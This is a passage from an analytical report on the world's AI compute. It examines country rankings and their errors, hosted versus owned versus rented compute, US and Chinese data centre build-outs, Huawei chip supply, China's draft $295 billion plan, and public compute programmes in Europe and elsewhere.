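Every row also depends on someone's definition of an AI chip. The rows based on speed use rated FLOP/s, which Epoch AI warns may not reflect how Huawei's chips perform in practice.

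### The claim that the United States has 93%

A claim from July 2026 puts the American share at 93%, far above the import estimate, even for the newest chips. The most likely explanation is that someone calculated a share of the very large data centres in a database and presented it as a share of the world total, but this is a guess based on the claim's date and the size of the number. Anyone using the figure should first find out what it is a share of.

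*US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Epoch AI's data centre database contained more than 60 huge sites, running or under construction, with about 12 million H100-equivalents in total. China had three of the top 60. The sites made up about 27% of the world's deployed AI compute.

Even if the United States had 93% of the compute at those sites, which hold 27% of the world's total, that would account for 25% of the world's compute (0.93 × 27%). The other 73% is at sites outside the database, so the American share of the total could be anywhere from 25% to 98%. The import estimate of 72% is within that range, so the two figures would not conflict.

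The database also over-represents the United States, where permits are easier to find and sites are larger. Its coverage is changing quickly. By September, Epoch AI estimated it at 44%, so a country's share of the database could have changed by several percentage points over the summer even if no country had installed new chips.

The lowest estimate of the American share is 54%, from Synergy Research Group, which Richardson and colleagues quote. It covers worldwide compute capacity in general. Ordinary cloud servers are spread more evenly across countries than accelerators are, so we would expect a lower American share.

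### The ranking that put the Emirates second

TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* ranks countries by total H100-equivalents. The United States comes first with 39.7 million and the United Arab Emirates second with 23.1 million. China is seventh with 400,000, behind India and France.

The ten countries in TRG's ranking total 79 million H100-equivalents, which cannot all have been in use in 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a world total of just over 15 million in January 2026, and even Cuofano's higher figure of 21.3 million is just over a quarter of TRG's total.

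TRG Datacenters' ranking uses 746 entries from Epoch AI's cluster database and does not separate planned clusters from running ones. Adding up only the clusters that Epoch AI marks as planned and that have about 280,000 H100-equivalents or more reproduces nearly all of the top six totals.

| Country | TRG total (millions) | Large planned clusters (millions) | Remainder (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
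| United States | 39.7 | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 | 22.5 | 0.6 |
| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 | 7.1 | 0.1 |
| South Korea | 5.1 | 5.1 | About 0 |
| France | 2.4 | 2.4 | About 0 |
| India | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| China | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

The remainders may include smaller planned clusters, so they are upper limits on the compute of the running clusters in the database. An Emirati official who took 23.1 million as the country's compute and planned safety testing on that basis would have planned for at least 38 times too much.

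Some of the planned entries were highly speculative. A single campus that Meta was rumoured to be considering accounts for 20 million H100-equivalents, half of the American total. Epoch AI marks it "Unlikely" and notes that the plans are vague and will very probably change. South Korea's entire total comes from one 3-gigawatt project.

Some national totals also count the same capacity twice. The Emirati figure includes 20 million H100-equivalents for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and another 2.5 million for Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster on the same campus. The Saudi figure counts the 300-megawatt first phase of a data centre at Neom both separately and as part of the full 1.5 gigawatts. Recording a project's stages separately is reasonable, but adding them together overstates the total.

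Epoch AI estimated the computing speed of many of these sites from their announced power and completion date, assuming that later chips will be more efficient. Its estimate for the planned Abu Dhabi campus, with an assumed completion date of 2030, is 4,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt, over three times the roughly 1,200 at large American sites now running Nvidia chips.

The problem is visible in TRG Datacenters' published figures, even without the database. TRG gives the Emirates 188,000 AI chips and 23.1 million H100-equivalents, so the average chip would have to be as fast as 123 H100s. The Saudi figures imply 133. Epoch AI's table counts Nvidia's GB200 as about 2.5 H100s. The mismatch arises because the largest planned sites in both countries have an estimated speed but no chip count, so they raise only the H100-equivalent total.

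China does badly in the ranking partly because little is known about its plans. Counting announced projects along with running ones raises the totals of countries whose companies make announcements. Federal Reserve staff, using the same database, charted running and planned clusters separately and left China out of the planned chart for lack of information.

### How the order changes with ownership and access

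The shares from import data measure the compute located in each country, which is what its regulators can most easily inspect, but the owners and users of those chips may be elsewhere. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) counts countries' positions in the wider AI supply chain, from materials to services, and shows how much the totals can depend on whether positions are counted by company headquarters or by where the work takes place. Companies with headquarters in Switzerland hold nine positions, but production and operations on Swiss territory account for only one. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov caution that neither kind of connection establishes government control.

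The United States has the most AI compute, whether chips are counted by location or by owner. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024, and that share excludes other American owners such as xAI.

The review of 775 data centre projects by Richardson and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much compute host countries lose in a ranking that credits it to the operator's home country. Among projects with a reported AI use, American companies operated 56% of the investment value and domestic companies 19%, while the remaining 25% had no identifiable operator. A typical host would therefore keep about a fifth of its AI compute in such a ranking, or 44% if all the unidentified operators were domestic. Applying the 56% to the 18% of world compute outside the United States and China would raise the American share by about 10 percentage points, to about 82%.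 This is only an illustration because the review's figures are rough and include planned projects.

In 26 countries, the researchers could link investment only to American operators, and in eight, including Ghana and Zambia, only to Chinese ones. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. Chinese operators accounted for just 5% of the total value, which the researchers think is an underestimate because data on Chinese projects are scarce.

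Even the Emirates' second place in planned compute depends on how compute is assigned to countries. The Emirati company G42 is to build the Abu Dhabi campus and operate it with several American companies, which are also expected to use it. If the campus is finished, much of its compute would count as Emirati by location and American by use.

Most studies of cloud compute have taken a territorial view, assigning chips to the country where they are located. Lehdonvirta, Wu and Hawkins (2024) mapped where public cloud companies had installed GPUs to assess each country's AI capacity. Richardson and colleagues object that such a map leaves out the legal claims of the operator's home government. The map is still a good guide to where chips fall under a domestic regulator's jurisdiction, but a country can score well on it without owning any of the chips it hosts.

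Counting rented chips makes the most difference for China, because American export controls restrict the chips that its companies can import but have long allowed them to rent chips abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that China has 4.6 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million that it uses remotely (cited in ServerNews, *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*). The rented chips increase China's total by more than a quarter, from about 3.6 million.

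ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also put remote access at about a fifth of China's compute in November 2026. Remote access made up a third of the chips suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. A ranking of countries by the compute they host therefore understates China's total compute, and it understates the compute Chinese developers can use to train those models even more.

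All of these numbers are uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* used two independent methods in April 2026. One added up chips from every source, and the other worked backwards from the compute that Chinese models need. Both gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including remote access. But ChinaTalk was confident in the figure only to within a factor of ten, and it has since cut its estimate of the rented share from over a third to a fifth.

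Accessible compute can also change suddenly. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre abroad that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. If officials enforce it strictly, China could lose much of its rented compute without any chips moving. The total compute hosted in countries such as Malaysia would not change at first.

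Countries' shares of accessible compute need not add up to 100%, because customers in Malaysia, China and Germany may all be able to rent the same cluster, though not all of it at the same time. Rankings by access should count the hours that each country's users buy, but cloud companies rarely publish those figures.

### Shares per head and per unit of GDP

Large countries tend to lead any ranking by total, so it can help to divide by population or by gross domestic product (GDP). Europe 2031 compares Europe's 5% share of compute with its share of world GDP, which is about 25%. The table extends the comparison, using rounded shares of world population and of GDP at market exchange rates. Europe here excludes Russia. A ratio of 1 would mean that a place's share of compute equals its share of population or GDP.

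| | Share of compute | Share of population | Share of GDP | Compute ÷ population | Compute ÷ GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4.2% | 26% | 17 | 2.8 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 17% | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Europe | 5% | 7.3% | 25% | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The United States has nearly 30 times as much compute per head as China. Europe has slightly more compute per head than China but far less relative to GDP. Using Europe 2031's lower figure of 5% for China would halve China's result on both measures, but China would still be ahead of Europe relative to GDP.

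A single data centre can greatly change a small country's compute per person. At the end of 2025, the United States had a little over 40 H100-equivalents per thousand people. A country of one million people with one data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents would have 100 per thousand, even if a foreign company used the whole site.

The ratio of compute to GDP is a fair guide to how heavily a country has invested in compute, or allowed others to invest in it there. Neither this ratio nor compute per person measures how much safety work a country needs, because testing a dangerous model takes the same number of chips in a country of five million people as in one of 500 million.

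### A checklist for reading a ranking

1. Find out whether planned clusters are included. If they are, remove them, and check that the stages of one project do not appear as separate sites.
2. Compare the sum of all the countries with an estimate of the world total for the same date. A sum above the world total means that the ranking is wrong or includes chips that do not exist yet.
3. Divide each country's H100-equivalents by its number of chips, if both are given. For chips sold in 2025, a result much above 2.5 needs an explanation.
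4. Look for the coverage. A share of known clusters or very large sites is not a share of the world, and China is usually the worst-covered large country.
5. Check the unit. Chip counts and gigawatts both raise China's share relative to H100-equivalents.
6. Decide whether the question is about hosted, owned or accessible compute, and see whether the ranking measures the same thing. Use hosted compute for what a regulator can inspect, owned compute for whose budget could pay for safety work, and accessible compute for what a country's developers can train.
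7. Check the date of the data, which may be much older than the article. If it is more than about six months old, look for a newer estimate before relying on the order of any countries that are close together.

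## What the United States and China have, what they plan, and how much of it to expect

A ranking of present compute should leave out planned data centres, but a government preparing safety testing for 2028 has to judge which of them will be running by then. American companies are building the largest sites very fast, though often months behind forecast, and they pay for nearly all the growth themselves. China has the money and electricity for a large state programme but too few advanced chips to equip it. Figures for future compute come from models and forecasts.

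### Judging an announcement

A data centre project usually goes through five stages, and each one leaves evidence that outsiders can check.

| Stage | Evidence to look for | When to count the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | The owner names a site, a size and a date | Not in any total for the next two years |
| Financed | Signed loans, a budget line or a firm chip order | As a possible addition, listed separately |
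| Permitted | Building, air quality and grid approvals | About two years after approval in the United States |
| Powered | A live substation or generators, with cooling installed | Within a year, allowing for some months of delay |
| Running | Chips at work and cooling fans turning | Now |

The last column is a rule of thumb, not a measured completion rate. Projects don't always go through the stages in order. For example, a company may order chips before it has a grid connection, and the missing stage then determines the earliest date the project could be finished.

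Parts of one campus can be at different stages, so a count of present compute should include only the buildings that are running. Huawei is building an AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, northern China. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, three of its buildings were running in November 2026, and a fourth, already structurally complete, should be running by late December. Huawei has started a fifth building but not a sixth, and a report that the campus could grow to 50 buildings remains unconfirmed.

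Satellite images often show when a building starts operating. At Horinger, Epoch AI looked for the coloured smears that turning fan blades leave over cooling towers in an image. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares such signs with the milestones companies announced for two sites, in Memphis and the Emirates, and notes where the images are inconclusive.

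Even if each project in a plan looks sound, the total may be more than suppliers can deliver. Three tests help:

1. Convert the plan into H100-equivalents and compare it with what chip makers can deliver to the country by the promised date.
2. Multiply the planned IT power by about 1.3, a typical factor in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, to get the facility power. Then check whether the grid or on-site generators can supply it.
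3. Add the country's usual wait between approval and first operation to the approval date.

A reported project of the Chinese developer DeepSeek looks much smaller after the first two tests. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* describes a site of about one gigawatt that could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. DeepSeek has not confirmed the project, so it counts as announced at best. Outlook Business' *DeepSeek bets on 160,000 Huawei chips to power AI push* reports that the plan calls for at least 160,000 of Huawei's new Ascend 950DT chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of those in 2026, so DeepSeek would need about half of that supply.

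Each 950DT has about half the speed of an H100, so the order equals about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures for the next Horinger building imply about 1.8 kilowatts of IT power per chip. The 160,000 chips would therefore need around 285 megawatts of IT power, or 370 megawatts for the whole facility, which is little more than a third of the announced gigawatt. DeepSeek also intends to use the chips mainly to run models rather than train them, so the site would create more need for monitoring and safeguards than for tests of new abilities.

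### What a year's delay costs

Delay is expensive enough that companies choose sites largely by how soon they can get power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) is a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. It models the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in each of ten countries, not including China. The model estimates each site's value over its life from expected revenue and the costs of construction, equipment, electricity, staff and taxes. In the model, an American site is worth about $10 billion.

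| Change at the American site | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Delay of 18 months | 877 |
| Delay of one year | 543 |
| Electricity price doubles | 441 |
| Delay of six months | 353 |
| State tax incentives end | 338 |
| Delay of three months | 178 |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | 172 |

At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month, so a year's delay postpones about $2.4 billion of revenue. The owner loses much less than that, because most of the money still arrives later. Even so, a company should be willing to pay double the American electricity price to open a year sooner.

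The model assumes that a large cloud company builds on new land, pays from its own cash and installs Nvidia's GB200 servers. It covers twelve years, includes the value of whatever remains at the end, and averages the results for sites that wait for the grid and sites that start on their own generators. Phillips-Robins and colleagues used mostly public data and trust the trends more than any one figure. The price of computing time is probably the least certain input, because it could change a lot in twelve years. A company that builds with borrowed money could lose more than the model estimates, because interest accumulates during a delay and lenders may withdraw.

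Projects take an average of about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates and 24 in the United States. Most of the other countries take two to three years, and Germany takes the longest. The American advantage is fragile, because one extra year would drop the United States to fifth of the ten countries, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

Based on the same figures, a safety review that delayed the opening of a 100-megawatt data centre by three months would cost its owner roughly $178 million. The owner would avoid this cost if it could complete the review during construction.

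### American capacity and spending

The United States had roughly 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, if its 72% share of recent supply also applies to Cuofano's world total of 21.3 million. That figure should more than double in 2026. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents worldwide that year. If the United States received 78% of them, the same share it received of all new compute in the first half of the year, it would add about 18 million, not counting the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves.

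The largest American technology companies plan to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* puts the figure at $725 billion. Some of this money will go to sites abroad. Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI data centres, hardware and networks reached 1.4% of American GDP in the first quarter of 2026, twice the earlier share. That is around $470 billion a year.

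$725 billion would pay for 19 gigawatts of IT power at Epoch AI's cost figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents would use about the same amount of power, at 1,200 per megawatt. The close match is partly luck, because Nvidia has other customers and American companies also use other chips, but it suggests that there will be enough chips for the planned spending.

Power and time are harder constraints. Facilities with 19 gigawatts of IT power need about 25 gigawatts in total, more than twice New York City's peak demand. Because the average wait after approval is 24 months, most of the chips bought in 2026 have to go into sites approved around 2024.

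Money could become a limit later. Epoch AI projected in June that the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. They would then need to borrow or draw on savings to keep building. In a later study of Anthropic's expansion, Epoch AI concluded that finance is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for the leading developers.

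#### The largest sites, and how late they run

In late 2025, Epoch AI projected when several American sites would pass one gigawatt of facility power. Its later figures allow a rough check of those projections, assuming that facility power is 1.3 times IT power and that each site's power grew in proportion to its compute.

| Site | Projected month | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle (Amazon) | January 2026 | Passed between late February and late March |
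| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | February 2026 | Passed after late May |
| Fayetteville (Microsoft) | March 2026, borderline | Not passed by November, at 0.83 gigawatts or less |
| Prometheus (Meta) | May 2026 | Probably not passed by November, at 0.88 gigawatts |

All four sites were late, even though construction was well under way when Epoch AI made its projections. An estimate for a site at that stage should therefore allow for a delay of a month or two to more than half a year.

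Epoch AI projects that the next record sites will be Goodnight, a site for Google DeepMind, with 2 million H100-equivalents in October 2027; QTS Cedar Rapids, with 3.5 million in November 2027; and Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million in January 2028. Hyperion would then have two and a half times the compute Colossus 2 has now. These projections fit the trend since August 2024, with the record for a single site doubling every seven months. A safety team preparing for a model trained at Hyperion should still allow for the site being half a year late.

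Stargate, the data centre programme of OpenAI and its partners, is further along at some sites than at others. In January 2025 the partners announced $500 billion of investment for about ten gigawatts of capacity. Their site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips that June and had an estimated 100,000 GB200s by December, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. It now has about a million H100-equivalents, four times as many as in December. Abilene has about 1.1 gigawatts of facility power, roughly a tenth of the announced total. The rest needs checking site by site, because success at one site is little evidence that another has finance or a grid connection.

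#### Private money and public limits

Private companies, which already own most of the world's AI compute, are responsible for most of this growth. None of the five largest American sites belongs to the government, and federal research computers are small by comparison. El Capitan, a Department of Energy supercomputer from 2024 used mainly for nuclear weapons research, has about 44,500 accelerators, each close to an H100 in 8-bit speed. Together they have 3% of the compute at Colossus 2. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, or about 250,000 H100-equivalents, which would be a quarter of Abilene's present capacity.

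Public authorities still control permits and grid connections. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point to tightening grid capacity, permit rules and political opposition. They also note that the fast American average comes largely from places such as Texas. Epoch AI's database lists 15 large sites in Texas, more than in any other state. A pause on new grid approvals there would therefore probably delay more planned compute than the same pause elsewhere, but it would not switch off sites already connected.

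Developers can get around a grid queue by installing their own gas turbines. In the Carnegie model, if turbine prices double, the owner pays $168 million more, less than a third of the cost of waiting a year. A grid pause may therefore lead developers to switch to on-site power rather than stop building.

### China's installed compute

China's official count of AI compute was 2,185 exaflops (EFLOPS, or 10^18 operations per second) at the end of June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай рассчитывает вчетверо увеличить вычислительные мощности для ИИ к 2030 году*. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives the June 2025 figure as 788 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic. The ministry's reported growth of 177% implies almost exactly the same starting figure, so the new count evidently also uses 16-bit arithmetic.

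An H100 does 0.989 × 10^15 16-bit operations per second, so one exaflop equals about 1,000 H100-equivalents. The June total is therefore about 2.2 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's independent estimate of 2.8 million, which includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Colossus 2 has about two thirds as much compute as the official Chinese total.

A month later, a second agency put the count at more than 2,450 exaflops. The difference equals about 270,000 H100-equivalents, nearly four times what Huawei makes in an average month. The two agencies probably count differently, so the rise is poor evidence of how fast China is building.

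Much of the state-backed capacity belongs to the East Data, West Computing programme. Since 2022 the Chinese government has used it to move computing from crowded eastern cities to regions with cheap land and energy, through eight national hubs and ten clusters of data centres. Horinger is part of one hub. ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026) reports that the area has 62 data centre projects at different stages and that electricity there costs about five US cents per kilowatt-hour. More than 80% of the area's computing serves Beijing, about 400 kilometres away.

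ABC Color cites an estimate by Tencent that GPUs in China's computing centres are in use less than 30% of the time on average. If that applied to the whole official total for July, fewer than 750,000 H100-equivalents would be in use on average. Many of the idle chips could presumably be used if there were more demand, so a plan that adds similar capacity could increase installed compute without increasing useful compute much.

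Better networks might let distant clusters train a model together. Ginger River Review's *China's Plan for a "High-Speed Rail" of Computing Power* summarises an article by Liu Yunjie, a Chinese network scientist, who cites tests in which training across sites 2,000 kilometres apart reached 98% of the efficiency of a single site. If that held for the largest models, scattered clusters would be far more useful for training than the OECD's warning about separate supercomputers suggests. But Liu has a stake in the result because he is proposing such a network, and a small test would be weak evidence about a run on 100,000 chips.

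### Huawei's chips and the Horinger data centre

The supply of chips limits Chinese compute. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, nearly double the 800,000 it made in 2025. The 2026 chips would equal about 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty range, the share would be at most 6%.

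The tightest part of the supply is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside a chip's arithmetic circuits and feeds them data. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign units before American export controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Using only Chinese-made memory, Huawei could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents a year by 2028, when Nvidia might ship nearly 100 million.

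Epoch AI's optimistic case for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, which assumes that China devotes 18 times as much raw silicon to this memory. Exame's *China quer quadruplicar capacidade de computação para IA até 2030* (2026), citing Nikkei Asia, reports an official goal of raising wafer output about fivefold within two years and 25-fold by 2030. Wafers are the silicon discs from which companies cut chips, and making more of them would not by itself solve the memory shortage.

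Counting in H100-equivalents may overstate Huawei's compute, because its software is less mature and leaves more of each chip idle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, could not finish a training run, and went back to Nvidia. But the gap is narrower for work that depends on memory bandwidth, as much inference does. By that measure, Huawei's output in 2028 would be about 3% of Nvidia's instead of 1%.

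Imports could increase China's compute faster than its own factories can. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so a sale of that size would more than double the official total for June 2026. Washington has agreed to allow H200 sales, but deliveries had not begun when Bloomberg reported on the Chinese plan.

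Epoch AI's November 2026 study checks this picture at one site, Horinger. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, the researchers calculated from the cooling equipment that four buildings could support 286 megawatts. The capacities of the substation and the backup generators were similar, at 304 and 230 megawatts. The researchers then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were inside.

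Horinger has an estimated 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, or about 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's study put this at 7% of Colossus 2, but the newer figure for Colossus 2 lowers it to 5.5%. The estimate relies partly on a report that about 76% of racks in the area are occupied. If every rack in the running buildings were full, the site would have around 107,000 H100-equivalents, still a small fraction of Colossus 2.

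Horinger also has plenty of power, but its chips get too little compute from it to be competitive. The site has 170 megawatts of IT power and about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with roughly 1,200 at large American sites with Nvidia chips. Epoch AI expects Horinger to have 141,000 H100-equivalents and twice its present power by early 2028.

### Has China adopted the $295 billion plan?

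China has adopted the idea of a national computing network, but the budget and the minimum share of domestic technology come from a draft. In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies were preparing to spend about $295 billion on data centres over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centres and connect them by 2028. Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of technology such as AI chips. The money would come mainly from long-term government bonds and state investment funds, with some from bank loans and private capital. The sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

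Two official documents followed. On 7 September, the industry ministry published a five-year plan for the communications sector. *Lianhe Zaobao*'s 中国拟有序部署十万卡级智算集群 (2026) reports that the plan sets targets of 9,800 exaflops of AI compute in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, and 3.8 trillion yuan (about $534 billion) of investment in information infrastructure. That sum also covers communications networks, so adding it to the $295 billion would probably count some spending twice.

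About a month later, the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued guidelines for an integrated national computing network. Ginger River Review notes that President Xi Jinping visited a computing hub a week later and warned against disorderly expansion. The guidelines make the network official policy, but they don't by themselves confirm the draft's budget or its rule on domestic technology. On the five-stage scale, the network counts as announced, and the $295 billion is one stage below that.

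Private companies would add to the state's spending. The draft excludes the data centres of firms such as Alibaba, which has set aside 380 billion yuan (about $54 billion) for AI infrastructure. A broader figure of $735 billion in some accounts includes the power grid, so it should not be used in a calculation of chips.

### From $295 billion to H100-equivalents

Turning the draft budget into compute requires four assumptions, and the results differ by a factor of seven.

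| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money spent on AI data centres by 2030 | $148 billion | $221 billion | $295 billion |
| Share of that money for sites with Chinese chips | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Full cost per H100-equivalent, Chinese chips | $140,000 | $80,000 | $40,000 |
| Full cost per H100-equivalent, foreign chips | None bought | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Compute from Chinese chips (millions) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 5.9 |
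| Compute from foreign chips (millions) | 0 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Total H100-equivalents (millions) | 1.1 | 3.6 | 7.7 |

The low case assumes that half of the money goes to network cables or remains unspent in 2030, and the middle case assumes that a quarter does. The draft's 80% rule applies to technology, so treating it as a share of money is a simplification.

The cost estimates for Chinese chips start from the Horinger data centre site. Epoch AI estimates that the present site costs $6.4 billion for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about $80,000 each. The next building, with newer chips, adds 37,000 for $5.1 billion, or almost $140,000 each. Both estimates equal about $38 billion per gigawatt, the same as Epoch AI's general cost model, so they are weak evidence of Chinese prices. Bloomberg notes that Chinese data centres generally cost less to build than American ones.

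The high case, at $40,000 per H100-equivalent, requires both cheaper construction and better chips. Epoch AI assumes a price of about $20,000 for a 950DT, which has half the speed of an H100, so the chips alone cost $40,000 per H100-equivalent. Huawei plans to double chip speed with each of its next two generations, but the high case is possible only if prices rise much more slowly than speed.

Foreign chips cost about $32,000 per H100-equivalent, at $38 billion per gigawatt and 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. The whole middle budget would buy 6.9 million H100-equivalents at that price, so the 80% rule would nearly halve the compute that China gets for its money. China may still prefer the rule, because the United States can cut off foreign chips.

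The chip test rules out the high case before 2029. If Huawei makes 1 million H100-equivalents a year from 2026 to 2028, a slightly generous assumption, and other Chinese makers add a quarter to that, China will produce about 3.7 million in three years. The middle case would take three fifths of them, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and other private buyers compete for the same chips. The high case needs 5.9 million, so it would depend on a steep rise in output in 2029 and 2030.

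Electricity is less of an obstacle. The middle case needs around 6 to 9 gigawatts of IT power spread over five years, depending on which Huawei chips the sites use. Construction time matters more. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the first walls to full operation, so money the state commits after 2028 will produce little running compute by 2030.

Estimates of 1 to 4 million H100-equivalents are therefore more credible than the rest of the result until Huawei's output visibly improves. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia ships the middle case of 3.6 million in about two months. The ministry's target implies an increase of about 8.3 million for the whole country from 2025 to 2030. The middle case would provide a little over two fifths of that increase, and private companies or other public programmes would have to provide the rest.

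### A forecast for the world

Europe 2031 projects the world's AI compute will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 gigawatts in 2031. The forecast assumes growth slows from 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, as chip factories run short of the machines that print the finest circuits. About 700 of these machines should exist by then, enough in theory to make 780 to 870 gigawatts' worth of AI chips from 2026 onwards. The forecast is possible if AI chips get about 40% of that capacity, and Europe 2031 considers 50% a conservative assumption.

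The growth rates have a large effect on the total. If growth were a tenth lower in each of five years, the total would be about 220 gigawatts instead of 370.

Europe 2031 also assumes that companies will build most of the projects they have announced in Europe, and it uses announcements to estimate other regions' shares. That is a weak assumption, because even American sites well under construction have run months late. For China, it assumes a 15% share in 2031, or about 55 gigawatts. Meeting the ministry's 2030 target would take only 21 to 36 gigawatts, depending on whether one uses Horinger's present or planned efficiency, so China would have to far exceed that target within a year.

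Funding may be the weakest point in the forecast. Europe 2031 bases its total on growth rates, supply bottlenecks and announced projects, without working out who would pay. At $38 billion per gigawatt, another 340 gigawatts would cost about $13 trillion, or $2.6 trillion a year for five years. That is more than three times what the largest American companies plan to spend in 2026, when their spending is already catching up with the cash they earn.

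## Compute programmes in Europe, the Gulf, India and other countries

Outside the United States and China, government-funded AI supercomputers are small. Europe's largest has about 24,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of Colossus 2's compute. The larger sites in these countries are private, serve foreign firms or have not been built yet. The evidence comes from official counts, press reports and announcements. It includes no formal models, and very little of it concerns safety spending.

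The table gives H100-equivalents where the chip types are known. An Nvidia Blackwell chip counts as 2.5 H100s, and an H200 or GH200 counts as one.

| Programme | Running (H100-equivalents) | Planned | Who pays | Who owns the chips | Who may use them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories and gigafactories | About 24,000 at the largest machine | Four or five gigafactories of about 100,000 chips each | EU, member states, private investors | Public bodies; European-led consortia for gigafactories | Researchers and companies |
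| France, public machines | About 1,600, without older chips | Alice Recoque, a larger supercomputer | French state and EU | Public bodies | Academic and industrial researchers |
| UK AI Research Resource | About 5,900 | About 106,000 by 2030 | British government | Universities and public bodies | Researchers and smaller companies |
| United Arab Emirates | Over 10,000 in Abu Dhabi's government cloud | 5-gigawatt campus, perhaps by 2030 | Emirati state and companies, American partners | G42 and American partners | Government (cloud); mainly American firms (campus) |
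| Saudi Arabia | At most about 100,000 in 2025 | 2.2 gigawatts | Mainly the state | HUMAIN and partners | Saudi and foreign customers |
| India | Over 45,000 chips on offer, types partly unknown | 10,000 more chips | Companies buy chips, state subsidises time | Private companies | Public bodies, start-ups, researchers |
| South Korea | About 1,500 used for one national model | Over 260,000 Nvidia chips | Companies and the state | Mostly companies | Mostly their owners |
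| Japan | About 6,100 at the ABCI 3.0 machine | More subsidised private clouds | State, with companies for the clouds | A public institute; cloud companies | Researchers and companies |
| Canada | Research clusters, no common total | C$2 billion programme; private sites of 3.6 gigawatts | Federal government, private developers | Universities and companies | Researchers and companies |

### The European Union and France

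The European Union's AI factories are public supercomputing centres, each with a machine for AI work and staff who help people use it. The largest machine in the network is JUPITER, at Jülich in Germany, which opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 GH200 chips. Others are much smaller. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, includes a planned $97 million factory for health research in Santiago de Compostela, Spain. Even if the whole budget went into a data centre, it would buy only about 3,000 H100-equivalents at Epoch AI's general cost of $38 billion per gigawatt.

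The four or five gigafactories the EU wants would be far larger, with about 100,000 processors each. They are part of InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the capital cost of a 100,000-chip cluster at $3 to 5 billion, so five would cost at most $25 billion, a small part of the €200 billion. With Blackwell chips, five would have about 1.25 million H100-equivalents in total, less than Colossus 2 has now. A site approved in early 2027 would open in 2029 or 2030 at the usual European pace of two to three years.

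Private companies will probably build most of Europe's compute. Europe 2031 projects that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and almost 21 gigawatts by 2031, based on a database of known and announced sites of at least 10 megawatts. Most of the current capacity is in the Nordic countries, but by 2031 France would lead with 37% of the total, or nearly 8 gigawatts. Norway and Germany would have 9% each. The French figure depends heavily on gigawatt-scale projects that have only been announced.

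France's public machines are tiny compared with the planned gigawatt sites. Jean Zay, a state supercomputer near Paris, gained 1,456 H100s in its latest upgrade. Adastra2, an addition to another state machine in Montpellier, cost €25 million and has 112 AMD accelerators, each about as fast as an H100. Researchers from universities and industry can apply for time on Adastra2 through a national allocation system. A French safety researcher can therefore get free computing time on a modest cluster, but access to the gigawatt sites will depend on what their owners choose to sell.

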